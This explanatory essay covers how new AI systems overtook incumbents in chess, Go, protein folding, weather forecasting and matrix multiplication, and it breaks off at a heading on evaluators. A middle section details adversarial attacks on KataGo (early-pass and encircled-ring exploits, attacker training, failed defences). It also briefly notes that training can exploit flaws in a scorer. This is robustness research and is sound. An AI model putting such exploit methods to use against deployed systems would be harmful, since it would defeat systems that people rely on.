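| Generals.io agent, 2026 | Mithraaaa and shimatetsu | 4 GPUs | 7 days | Won 189–67 and 32–18 |
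| Slay the Spire: Amber Eye | Best human players | One desktop computer | About a month | Won 90 of 100 games; approaching top-level play |

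## How incumbents catch up, and how long a lead lasts

Stockfish, the engine that AlphaZero overtook in 2017, is again the strongest chess program in public competition. AlphaZero's published version probably stayed ahead of Stockfish for little more than a year. Volunteers copied AlphaZero's method, while Stockfish's developers kept improving their engine and later added a neural network. Human Go players have not caught up, and the best of them still needs a head start to beat a leading program.

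### Leela Chess Zero and the championship finals

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on AlphaZero's method, appeared on January 9, 2018, five weeks after DeepMind's first AlphaZero paper. Gary Linscott, a Stockfish developer, led the work and adapted the code of the volunteer Go program Leela Zero. Volunteers' computers download Leela's latest network, play training games with it and send the games to a central server.

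In April 2018 Leela entered the lowest division of the Top Chess Engine Championship. It won one of its 28 games, and only because its opponent crashed. Ten months later it reached the final and lost to Stockfish by one point. It won the title in May 2019.

Each final consists of 100 games. The organisers choose the openings, and the engines play each opening twice, once with each colour.

| Final ended | Winner | Runner-up | Score | Stockfish's evaluation |
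|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | Stockfish | Leela | 50.5–49.5 | Handwritten |
| May 2019 | Leela | Stockfish | 53.5–46.5 | Handwritten |
| October 2019 | Stockfish | AllieStein | 54.5–45.5 | Handwritten |
| April 2020 | Leela | Stockfish | 52.5–47.5 | Handwritten |
| July 2020 | Stockfish | Leela | 53.5–46.5 | Handwritten |
| October 2020 | Stockfish | Leela | 54.5–45.5 | Mostly network |
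| February 2021 | Stockfish | Leela | 53–47 | Mostly network |
| August 2021 | Stockfish | Leela | 56–44 | Mostly network |
| April 2022 | Stockfish | KomodoDragon | 59.5–40.5 | Mostly network |
| November 2022 | Stockfish | Leela | 58.5–41.5 | Mostly network |
| April 2023 | Stockfish | Leela | 52–48 | Mostly network |
| October 2023 | Stockfish | Leela | 52–48 | Network |
| June 2024 | Stockfish | Leela | 57–43 | Network |
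| January 2025 | Stockfish | Leela | 58.5–41.5 | Network |
| September 2025 | Stockfish | Leela | 57.5–42.5 | Network |
| April 2026 | Stockfish | Reckless | 59–41 | Network |

Until July 2020, Leela and the handwritten Stockfish were about equally strong. Over their four finals in that period, Leela scored 202 points and Stockfish 198. Chance could have decided any of them, since the margin of error on 100 such games is roughly four to six points either way. The results also depended on the organisers' choice of machines, because Leela runs on GPUs and Stockfish on ordinary processors.

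Leela missed the October 2019 final even though it lost no games in the qualifying division. It drew too often with the weaker engines and won only nine games, while Stockfish and AllieStein, a related engine with a different search algorithm, won 14 each.

More than two and a half years after AlphaZero's first match, a traditional engine could still win the championship. It was much better than the one AlphaZero had beaten. Since 2013, Stockfish's developers have tested proposed changes on Fishtest, a network of volunteers' computers. Each changed version plays up to tens of thousands of games against the current one, and the developers keep the change only if the results pass a statistical test. Stockfish gained 120 Elo points in the first year of this system. By November 2026, Fishtest had played more than 10.3 billion games.

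### NNUE: a small network inside a fast search

In August 2020 Stockfish's developers replaced most of its handwritten evaluation with a small neural network called NNUE, a reversed abbreviation of "efficiently updatable neural network". Yu Nasu designed NNUE in 2018 for shogi engines, which use the same kind of search as Stockfish, and Hisayori Noda adapted it to chess.

A traditional search evaluates millions of positions a second, so a large network would be too slow. But most positions in the search differ from the previous one by a single move, so NNUE can reuse most of its earlier computation.

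The first version had about 41,000 yes-or-no inputs. Each one represents a king on one square and another piece on a second square, such as "white king on g1 and black knight on f6". At most 30 inputs are on for each king, one for each piece on the board that isn't a king. Each input has 256 weights, and the first layer adds up the weights of all the inputs that are on. Doing this from scratch for one king takes up to 30 × 256 = 7,680 additions.

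Suppose the knight now moves from f6 to e4. One input switches off and another switches on, so the program subtracts 256 weights and adds 256 others. That takes 512 operations instead of 7,680. A capture needs one more round of subtractions. A king move changes every input that involves that king, so the program has to recalculate that king's sums in full.

The program keeps 256 sums for each king. Three small layers then turn these 512 numbers into a single score, using about 17,000 multiplications, compared with about 1.5 billion per position for AlphaZero's network. NNUE also uses small whole numbers, which an ordinary processor can handle many at a time, so Stockfish still doesn't need a GPU.

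The old Stockfish supplied the first training data by searching millions of positions to a moderate depth, and the network learned to predict the resulting scores. As in AlphaZero's training, the network learned to produce in one step what had previously required a search. Later networks trained on data from Leela's self-play games, which the project shares publicly. The volunteers who built Leela by copying AlphaZero therefore also supplied training data for the engine AlphaZero had beaten.

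In tests before Stockfish's developers adopted the network, the new version beat the old one by 93 Elo points over 60,000 fast games on one processor thread, and by 89 points over 40,000 games on eight threads. Both figures are well above AlphaZero's 52-point lead over Stockfish 8. These results probably overstate the gain against other engines, as matches against an engine's own predecessor usually do. In October 2020, in its first final with the network, Stockfish scored only one point more against Leela than it had in July, although Leela had also improved.

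Stockfish continued to use its handwritten formula in some positions until July 2023, when the developers removed it entirely.

### The leading engines in 2026

Stockfish has won all eleven finals since it adopted the network. If the two finalists were equally strong each time, a given engine would win eleven in a row about once in 2,000 attempts. The margins of victory are weaker evidence of its strength, because the organisers have moved to more lopsided openings to reduce draws. The final of February 2019 had 81 draws, and the one of April 2026 had 36.

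Stockfish 19 came out on September 5, 2026. Leela is no longer clearly second, having finished the 2026 championship behind Reckless, which, like Stockfish, combines a traditional search with an NNUE network. Leela is still close to Stockfish in some events, and lost the championship's cup final in November 2026 by only one point, 11.5–12.5.

Leela has also moved away from AlphaZero's design, so neither design from the 2017 match is at the top of chess in its original form. Leela switched to transformers in 2022, and most of its newer networks learn from a fixed collection of earlier self-play games instead of starting from random play.

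### How long AlphaZero's lead lasted

AlphaZero never played in public and DeepMind never released it, so any estimate of how long its lead lasted has to rely on evidence from other engines.

Stockfish's own rate of progress gives one estimate of when it caught up with AlphaZero. In January 2018 AlphaZero was about 50 points ahead of the newest development version of Stockfish. The forum estimate of 112 points between Stockfish 8 and Stockfish 10, released two years apart, implies a gain of about 55 points a year. At that rate Stockfish would have caught up around the end of 2018, though it might have taken somewhat longer because the 112 points may also be inflated.

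Leela's results give a later date, May 2019. Leela almost matched a Stockfish newer than version 10 that February and won the title in May. If the published AlphaZero was about as strong as Stockfish 10, as one forum analyst concluded, Leela had probably passed AlphaZero by then. AlphaZero's lead therefore lasted roughly 12 to 17 months, counting from the first paper in December 2017. A fairly safe upper limit is 33 months, when Stockfish 12 came out with NNUE.

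This estimate applies only to the version of AlphaZero in DeepMind's 2018 paper. DeepMind had already changed the system by the time the paper appeared, and could have trained it further or given it a larger network. AlphaZero lost its lead partly because DeepMind stopped entering improved versions in competitions, and it might otherwise have stayed ahead for years.

### Human Go players against KataGo

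In Go, the incumbents were human players, who have not regained the lead. Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, lost to the Korean program HanDol in January 2019, when he was 18. He said afterwards that it would be "a little difficult" for his generation of professionals to win even if they worked hard, Aju News reported.

In July 2026 Shin played three games against KataGo in Seoul and won two. He had a two-stone handicap in all three, according to Live in the Future's *The World's Most AI-Like Go Player Just Beat AI*, meaning that he started with two black stones on the board before KataGo made its first move. The Korean news site 이데일리 called the series "handicap-adjusting" in *두 점 먼저 놓고도 못 넘은 AI의 벽…신진서, 카타고에 불계패* (2026), which suggests that the number of stones could have changed between games.

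| Game | Handicap | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 17 | Two stones | Shin resigned |
| July 19 | Two stones | Shin won by 4.5 points |
| July 21 | Two stones | Shin won by 11.5 points |

The time limits also favoured Shin. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报, reports that he had five hours per game and then 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and had to stop computing while Shin was thinking.

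Lantz, in *go lives*, compares the handicap to one extra move at the start of the game and calls it a slight advantage. 羊城晚报 values it at about 17 points of territory, and Live in the Future at 18 to 18.5. Seventeen points is a very large lead between top professionals, who often win by only a few. The descriptions are compatible because an early move on an empty board is worth a lot.

Live in the Future subtracts Shin's winning margins from the value of the handicap and concludes that KataGo was effectively 13.5 points better in the second game and about 7 points better in the third. These figures are unreliable because a player who is ahead often gives up a few points to keep the position simple. The series result is a better guide, but Shin's two wins in three games are consistent with a true winning chance of anywhere from 9% to 99%. On this evidence, the gap under these conditions is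 around two stones, but it could easily be one or three.

Shin's approach may have made the gap look smaller than it is. In the first game he attacked early and lost badly. In the second he chose an opening with a long, well-studied sequence of moves, which settled a large part of the board while he was still ahead, and then avoided fights where he could. KataGo learns mainly from games against equally strong copies of itself, so its training includes few games in which it has to recover from a bad start against a weaker player. Shin noticed that it did not try risky, unlikely moves when it was behind.

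A version trained for handicap games might well win after giving its opponent two stones. Something similar has already happened in chess, where special versions of Leela set traps for human opponents and have beaten grandmasters after starting without a knight.

### The gap ten years after AlphaGo

Before AlphaGo, programs had beaten players of the top professional rank only when given a handicap of four or five stones, according to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*. In 2026 the best human player needed a two-stone handicap against a program. That is a shift of six or seven stones in little more than a decade.

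Much of that shift had probably happened by 2019. That December, Lee Sedol played three games against HanDol. He won the first with a two-stone handicap, lost the second with no handicap, and lost the third with two stones again (The Korea Times, 2021). His handicap was worth less than a normal two-stone handicap because the program received compensation points, which are unusual in a handicap game (Smith, 2019, *Human vs AI handicap go*). HanDol and KataGo are different programs, so comparing the two matches doesn't measure a trend, but there is no sign that the gap in stones has grown much since 2019.

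This is surprising, because KataGo became hundreds of Elo points stronger in a single training run that began the same month. One possible reason is that programs are running out of room to improve. Go players used to say that a top professional would need about three stones against a perfect opponent. If that is roughly right, a program can gain hundreds of Elo points against other programs while gaining only a fraction of a stone against people.

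Human players have also improved by studying with programs. Shin trains with KataGo every day and credits it with helping him become the world's top player. In a 2022 study that Live in the Future cites, 37.5% of his moves matched KataGo's first choice, compared with an average of 28.5% for professionals. But he told reporters that "it is impossible to beat AI on even terms at this point."

Shin can learn from KataGo's moves, but he can't copy its network or search 100,000 positions before each move. Stockfish's developers could add an entire evaluation method from shogi to their engine within months. This is probably why AlphaZero's lead over Stockfish lasted only about a year, while programs have led people in Go for nearly a decade and in chess for longer.

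### Why some leads last longer than others

Publication did the most to shorten AlphaZero's lead. DeepMind's papers gave Leela's developers a method they knew would work, and Leela Zero gave them code to start from. When the full AlphaZero paper appeared in December 2018, the developers adopted details that the first paper had left out, which made Leela stronger and its training more efficient. They still needed more than a year to win the championship, partly because they depended on donated computing power. Leela now plays about a million training games a day, so it would need about six weeks to play the 44 million games AlphaZero played in nine hours.

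Once a method is public, a leader's remaining advantage comes mostly from having more compute. Cheaper chips and better methods shrink this advantage if the leader doesn't improve. If they double what a rival can do with the same budget each year, a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute catches up in a little over three years. In Go, KataGo matched ELF OpenGo with a fiftieth of the compute about a year later. At that pace, a tenfold advantage would disappear in about seven months.

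An incumbent can catch up even faster if it needs only part of the new method. Stockfish's developers kept their fast search and replaced the engine's weakest part with a learned one, so they did not have to build a better AlphaZero. They also already had a testing system, which let them check within days whether the change worked. A company that can't replace part of its product this way would have to start over.

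However, publishing code does not always shorten a lead. Stockfish publishes all its code and has held the title for more than six years. Rivals can copy each improvement, but its developers can use rivals' ideas too, and few projects can match the amount of testing its volunteers provide.

Secrecy would probably have prolonged AlphaZero's lead, but perhaps by only a year or two. Without DeepMind's papers, Leela's developers would have had to find the method themselves, and more than twenty years of earlier attempts to teach a neural network chess had not produced a top engine. By 2017, however, other researchers already had the necessary ideas. Anthony and his colleagues developed the same training loop for Hex that year without knowing of DeepMind's work.

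A shortage of chips could keep a leader ahead for longer, because rivals who knew the method would still be unable to use it at full scale. This matters most where training takes a lot of compute and nobody has found a way to reduce it. In chess and Go, volunteers and individual researchers found ways to use much less compute within two years. A leader that kept both its method and its results secret would also give rivals less reason to look for such reductions, since they might not know that anyone had overtaken them.

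## Weaknesses that a win over the incumbent does not reveal

A match against the incumbent measures how a new system does against one opponent. Another opponent, even one much weaker than the incumbent, may do far better against the new system if it has practised against it. In 2022 KataGo was much stronger than any human Go player, yet it lost 97% of its games against a program that a novice could beat.

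### Exploitability

Suppose the incumbent at rock-paper-scissors always plays scissors. A newcomer that always plays rock wins every game, but anyone who notices the newcomer's habit can beat it every time by playing paper.

Exploitability measures this weakness as the average result of the best counter-strategy against a player, minus the average result when both sides play perfectly. If a win counts as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, perfect play in rock-paper-scissors averages 0. The newcomer that always plays rock has an exploitability of 1, the maximum. A player who chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, has an exploitability of 0.25, because an opponent who always plays paper wins half the games and loses a quarter. Choosing each option a third of the time lowers exploitability to 0 but only breaks even against the incumbent, so the least exploitable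 strategy would not win the match.

In a game as large as Go, nobody can calculate the best counter-strategy. Researchers can train an attacking program instead, and its results give a lower bound on the exploitability. If the attacker wins 97% of its games, playing each colour equally often, the exploitability is at least 0.97 − 0.03 = 0.94. If the attacker fails, a better one might still succeed.

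### The attack on KataGo

Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained attackers of this kind in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. Their method was close to AlphaZero's, but the attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself. It learned only from its own moves, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run that network on any position but had no direct access to its weights. The attacker started from random play, so its first opponents were early, weaker versions of KataGo. As the attacker improved, the team matched it against later versions and then let KataGo search more positions per move.

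The team's first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early. Under the computer rules KataGo used, a player gets no points for an area that still contains enemy stones, even if those stones could not escape capture. After KataGo's last move, its network estimated an average lead of about 135 points, even though KataGo was one move away from losing by 86. The attacker took only 20 GPU-days to train and won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search, but it rarely won once KataGo searched 16 positions per move. A hand-written rule against early passing stopped it completely.

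Wang's team added that rule to KataGo and trained a new attacker. Training took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% of the compute used to train the KataGo network it faced, but more than four times as much as KataGo's entire June 2019 run. The attacker also beat KataGo without the extra rule, as the table shows. It searched only 600 positions per move.

| Positions KataGo searched per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
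|---|---|---|
| None (network only) | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The team estimates that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Searching ten million positions takes more than an hour per move on high-end home hardware, so extra search is not a practical defence.

The attacker plays badly against other opponents. A novice on the team beat it, and its results in more than 2,300 public games on the KGS Go server put it at about novice level. Elo can't describe this situation because it assumes that results are transitive. The attacker's 97.3% score against KataGo corresponds to a lead of more than 600 Elo points, which would place a novice-level program far above KataGo.

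### The encircled-group error

In Go, the empty points touching a group of connected stones are called its liberties. The opponent captures the group and removes it from the board by filling all of them.

The attacker first places a small group that looks doomed and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring from the outside and captures it, which usually decides the game. Until move 189 of one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, KataGo could still have saved the ring with moves that a person might find after a few months of playing Go. But its network typically predicts a win with more than 99% confidence for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

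People can use the same trick. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team, learned it from the attacker's games. Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick* places Pelrine one level below the top amateur ranking. Without computer help, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo that was then the strongest program on KGS. Pelrine also won after giving the program three, five and nine extra stones at the start. By comparison, Shin Jin-seo needed a two-stone advantage to win his series against KataGo.

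### Why self-play missed it

David Wu, KataGo's creator, suggested an explanation in the comments on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, a forum post about the attack. KataGo used a convolutional network, whose layers mostly pass information between neighbouring points. It could count liberties simply by passing a running total from stone to stone along the group. This works for a line of stones, but in a ring the total can keep going round. Four liberties then become eight on the second lap and twelve on the third, so a ring that is close to capture looks safe.

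Wu supported this with edited positions. When he broke the ring but kept the inner group surrounded, the misjudgement disappeared. Counting correctly around a ring requires a more complicated method, which the network was unlikely to learn because large, vulnerable rings are rare. Wu estimates that they appear in fewer than 0.1% of ordinary games. The network's self-play opponents didn't exploit the error either, because they shared it.

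Search can make up for some of the network's mistakes, but it relies on the same network to choose and evaluate moves. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo had lost to an earlier version of the attacker by choosing the wrong move. After searching 500,000 positions, KataGo found a winning move in eight of the ten. The final attacker set longer traps, and in five positions from its games, KataGo still chose a losing move after searching a billion positions.

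### Attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with these rings, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of its 50 games against a new KataGo network that searched only 32 positions per move. Wang's team then gave the attacker another 1,155 GPU-days of training, and it won 47% of its games against the same network at 4,096 positions per move.

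Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later KataGo networks that had trained on many more ring positions, as well as two other defences. For the first, they ran nine rounds in which they trained KataGo to beat the latest attacker and then trained the attacker to win again. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself. For the second, they replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly. This should have removed the error if the convolutional design had caused it.

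All three defences worked fairly well against the original attacker, but none withstood an attacker trained against the defended program. The table gives results when the defended program searched 65,536 positions per move.

| Defence | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Training on ring positions (KataGo, May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

The transformer program was weaker than KataGo to begin with, so its figure isn't directly comparable with the other two. But its failure shows that the problem isn't limited to convolutional networks. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, though they don't rule out a more general weakness of neural networks.

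All of the attackers in the table captured rings, but the rings had different shapes. People find the variations about equally easy to handle, but KataGo's training on some shapes did not carry over well to others. Wu points out in the comments on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work, that rings can differ in size, the space inside them, the strength of the groups around them and many other ways. An attacker needs to find only one or two combinations of these that work.

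The defences made attacks harder. Tseng's team trained another attacker against the final arms-race network, using less than 5% of the compute used to train that network. The attacker won 81% of its games when the network searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when the network searched 4,096.

A network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers may do better. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) placed transformer layers between convolutional ones and tested the mixed network in 720 games that started with a ring already on the board. The original attacker succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 70% against a purely convolutional network. However, they did not train a new attacker against the mixed network, and the other defences failed that test.

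In the arms race, finding new attacks took 18 times as much compute as defending against them. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a faster method called MADRID, which searches for situations where a trained program does badly, without training an attacker first. Finding attacks faster would let developers train against many more of them, but it would also help anyone who wanted to exploit the program.

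*Transformers are here*, an announcement by the Go analysis company AI Sensei, reports that KataGo's new transformer networks misread complicated fights less often. That is encouraging for ordinary games, but the earlier transformer's losses suggest that the new design alone won't remove the weakness.

### Changed boards and rules

A game program can also do worse when the task changes slightly, even if nobody is attacking it. KataGo trains on several board sizes, but by default 35% of its games are on the standard 19×19 board and only 4% on 9×9. Wu wrote in the forum thread *A new run of KataGo released* that KataGo was extremely strong on all the sizes it had trained on, but could not match specialised programs on 9×9. The project later spent several months training a separate 9×9 network on three GPUs, which is much stronger on that board than the main networks, according to KataGo's release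 notes. In May 2026 KataGo still offered separate networks for 9×9 and for boards larger than 19×19.

Board size also affects whether a test will reveal a weakness. The ring attacker practised on boards from 7×7 upwards, but it beat KataGo only on boards of at least 12×12, where it had room to build the ring.

A system can also mishandle a rule that rarely matters. Many versions of Go forbid a move that repeats an earlier position of the whole board. Tseng and colleagues found an attack in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because of this rule. The attack won 91% of its games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 512 positions per move. The network receives information about which moves the rule forbids, but Wu reports in comments on *Beyond the Board* that its predictions in these positions stay the same when the repetition rule changes. In nearly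 all other positions, ignoring the exact rule does no harm.

Retraining can be quick if a developer knows that the rules have changed. KataGomo (2025), a project that adapts KataGo to other games, trained a program for Pente, a game in which players try to get five in a row and capture pairs of stones. Training took 270 million games and about eight days' worth of computation on one gaming graphics card. The greater risk is a change that nobody notices, or one that seems too small to require retraining.

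### How much the weakness matters

KataGo is still an extremely strong player. The ring error is rare in ordinary games, and Wang's team knows of no one who exploited it in the roughly three years between KataGo's release and their attack, even though many professionals used the program. Training can also teach KataGo to resist any one known attack fairly quickly, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

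People have blind spots too. Backgammon experts, for example, repeated an inferior opening move for thirty years. A commenter on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* compares the attack to training a program on millions of queries to a simulated Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion. The commenter doubts that someone who used the program's findings to beat Carlsen could really take credit for the win.

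It is fair to doubt that Pelrine is better at Go than KataGo. But a human champion such as Magnus Carlsen would probably change his play after losing the same way twice, while the program Pelrine played on KGS lost 14 games to him. A novice can also learn to avoid the trap from a short explanation, whereas KataGo still lost to new versions of it after more than a year of training on examples.

The risk of relying on a newly dominant system therefore depends on how it is used. A Go player who reviews ordinary games with KataGo will rarely encounter the error. But some systems, such as a financial trading program, might face opponents who can profit from their failures and practise on a copy. In such cases, a system's results against the previous incumbent are a poor guide to how it will perform.

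Keeping the system private offers only limited protection. The attacker that was trained only against KataGo won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Pelrine, who understood the idea behind the attack, also beat Leela Zero when it searched 100,000 positions per move.

Before relying on a new system, its owner can train an attacker against it. For KataGo, this would have added about 14% to the training compute. The owner should be careful about using a second AI system as a check. KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo came from separate projects, but all three learned by self-play and all three misjudge rings of stones. In this case, a competent amateur watching the game would be a better safeguard.

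## Fast overtaking outside games, where answers can be scored automatically

Board games give a program an exact simulator to practise on and a rule that decides who won. Many scientific tasks have no such simulator, but in place of the rule they have an automatic scorer, a program or fixed dataset used to score any proposed answer without human opinion. Examples include a program that checks mathematical proofs and a set of laboratory measurements that the entrants haven't seen.

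These tasks have no opponent who might search for weaknesses the way Wang's attacker did against KataGo. But training rewards whatever scores well, so a flaw in the scorer can lead the system to produce answers that nobody wanted. If there is no simulator, the training data has to come from somewhere else, such as decades of laboratory work.

### AlphaFold and protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Measuring a single shape in a laboratory can take months or years. Since 1994, researchers have held a contest every two years, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), to test programs that predict these shapes. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021), who helped to assess the 2020 contest, describe it in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* as doubly blind, meaning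 that entrants don't know the measured shapes and assessors don't know who made each prediction.

The usual score, GDT_TS, is the average of the percentages of the chain that a prediction places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of the measured positions. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and an atom is one to a few ångströms wide. If the four percentages are 60%, 85%, 95% and 100%, the score is 85.

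The incumbents were academic methods. According to *Starting at Go*, by about 2010 researchers had largely given up on predicting protein shapes from physics alone and turned to evidence from evolution. Amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together as a species evolves, even if they are far apart in the chain, so comparing the sequences of many related proteins shows which ones probably touch.

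DeepMind began working on the problem in 2016. Its first AlphaFold won the 2018 contest with good models of 24 of the 43 hardest structures, against 14 for the runner-up. The team redesigned the system for the 2020 contest. *Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14* reports an average score of 88 for AlphaFold 2, with a typical error of about 1.5 ångströms.

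AlphaFold 2 far outscored the other entrants. Assessors calculate a z-score for each target, the number of standard deviations by which an entry beats the average entry. *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* reports that AlphaFold 2's z-scores added up to 244, while the closest of its 145 competitors reached 92. *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* identifies the runner-up as the team of David Baker, a leading protein scientist.

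DeepMind trained the final network for about 11 days on 64 TPU chips (128 cores). That is about 17,000 chip-hours, slightly fewer than AlphaZero needed to pass Stockfish, although the chips were two generations newer. The project took more than four years.

More computing power could not have replaced the laboratory data that DeepMind used to train AlphaFold 2. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* credits the earlier progress of evolutionary methods to deep learning, the rapid growth of genetic sequencing, and the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of measured structures. The archive opened in 1971 and held about 170,000 structures by 2020. AlphaFold 2 also generated some of its own training data by predicting the shapes of about 350,000 other proteins and training on the predictions it rated most reliable. This was somewhat like self-play, except that no scorer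 checked the predictions, so the system still needed the laboratory structures to stay accurate.

Baker's team published RoseTTAFold, a program nearly as accurate as AlphaFold 2, in July 2021, about eight months after the contest. DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's code the same month. DeepMind did not enter the 2022 contest, but many of the best entries were built on AlphaFold 2.

### Weather forecasting

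The incumbent in weather forecasting was the physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which divides the atmosphere into a grid and calculates how each part affects its neighbours. *GraphCast* (2022) introduced a DeepMind neural network that beat the centre's main single forecast on 90% of 1,380 targets. Each target combined a weather variable, an altitude and a number of days ahead.

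GraphCast takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, predicts the state six hours from now, and feeds the prediction back in. Forty of these steps produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute. Training on 39 years of weather records took about four weeks on 32 TPUs, or 21,500 device-hours.

Huawei had announced Pangu-Weather, which also beat the centre's forecast, a month before GraphCast. Researchers had begun testing neural networks for global forecasting in about 2018, so the field took four or five years to pass an incumbent that had improved steadily for decades.

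One weakness of these early systems came from how they were scored. GraphCast was trained to minimise squared error, which favours vague forecasts. Suppose a storm is equally likely to drop 20 mm of rain on either of two towns and will miss the other. Forecasting 20 mm for one town and none for the other gives an error of zero half the time and 20² + 20² = 800 the other half, for an average of 400. Forecasting 10 mm for both towns always gives 10² + 10² = 200. The second forecast has half the average error, even though it describes weather that can't happen. Newer systems avoid this by producing a range of possible forecasts. One of them, DeepMind's GenCast, beat the centre's range of forecasts on 97% of 1,320 targets in 2024.

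GraphCast also depends on the physics model it beat. It was trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF made by combining old observations with its physics model, which fills in places and times where nobody took a measurement. Each new forecast also starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) explains that the centre makes this estimate by combining new observations with a recent short-range forecast. GraphCast therefore still relies on the physics model for its starting point, although it predicts the weather that follows more accurately.

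ECMWF adopted the new method much as Stockfish's developers adopted NNUE. Its own AI model, AIFS, became operational in February 2025, a little over two years after the GraphCast paper, and a version that produces a range of forecasts followed in July. Both run alongside the physics model. In October 2026 the centre added experimental AI forecasts of dust and reactive gases (Snell, *ECMWF introduces AIFS-COMPO, a new AI system for atmospheric composition forecasting*, 2026). In December it extended its experimental AI forecasts to six weeks ahead (Snell, *AIFS-SUBS*, 2026).

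ECMWF is also trying to remove the dependence on the physics model. In November 2026 it began bringing AI-DOP, which forecasts directly from observations, into real time. ECMWF reports that AI-DOP can capture significant weather events, but that is a weaker test than the 1,380 targets used for GraphCast, so the physics model is still needed. ECMWF's *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* (2026) announces a replacement for ERA5 that will cover more than 75 years. The first part is due in late 2027, which suggests that this kind of training data improves slowly.

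### AlphaTensor and matrix multiplication

Computers spend much of their time multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The standard method takes 8 multiplications to multiply two 2×2 matrices. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with 7. His method also works when each entry is itself a matrix, so applying it at both levels multiplies two 4×4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64.

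DeepMind's AlphaTensor (2022) turned the search for such methods into a single-player game. The game starts with a three-dimensional table of numbers that represents the calculation. Each move subtracts a pattern that corresponds to one multiplication, and the game ends when every number is zero. Fewer moves mean a faster method. The game has an exact simulator and an exact scorer, so AlphaZero's approach could work here, although the number of possible moves is enormous.

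AlphaTensor found a 47-multiplication method for 4×4 matrices, but it works only in arithmetic where every number is 0 or 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. In the same arithmetic, AlphaTensor reduced the record for 5×5 matrices from 98 multiplications to 96. Within a week of the announcement, the mathematicians Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer reached 95 by modifying AlphaTensor's method.

### The AlphaEvolve search loop

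AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in May 2025, doesn't train a network for each problem. It uses existing language models to write and improve computer programs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how it works. A person first supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator that scores programs. The system then repeats four steps:

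1. **Propose.** A language model receives earlier programs from a database and suggests a change to the code.
2. **Score.** The system runs the changed program, and the evaluator grades the result.
3. **Keep.** Correct programs with high scores go into the database.
4. **Vary.** The system picks programs for the next round, including some that differ from the current best in length or structure, so that the search doesn't get stuck on one idea.

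For matrix multiplication, each program in the database searches for a multiplication method. A useful change might replace the program's optimisation procedure with a faster one. The program's score depends on how few multiplications the method it finds uses.

*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports AlphaEvolve's results on matrix multiplication for 54 matrix sizes. AlphaEvolve matched the best known method for 38 sizes, improved on it for 14 and did worse on the other two. One improvement reduced the number of multiplications needed to multiply a 3×4 matrix by a 4×7 matrix from 66 to 63. AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement on Strassen's 49 in 56 years.

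That saving grows with the size of the matrices, because the method can treat a large matrix as a 4×4 arrangement of blocks and divide each block again. For N×N matrices, the work grows as:

- Strassen: N^(log₂ 7) ≈ N^2.807
- AlphaEvolve: N^(log₄ 48) ≈ N^2.792

Theorists already knew of methods with much lower exponents, but these only pay off for matrices far too large to be practical.

AlphaEvolve's lead was again short. In June 2025, Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic published a 48-multiplication method that doesn't need complex numbers. For 3×3 matrices, the record is still Julian Laderman's 23 multiplications from 1976, and researchers have turned to reducing the number of additions, as in *A 60-Addition, Rank-23 Scheme for Exact 3x3 Matrix Multiplication* (2025).

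Others also copied AlphaEvolve's search method. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) applies OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve, to a different mathematical problem. The paper contrasts this approach with TTT-Discover, a rival that keeps training the language model on the problem being solved.

### What the evaluator can miss

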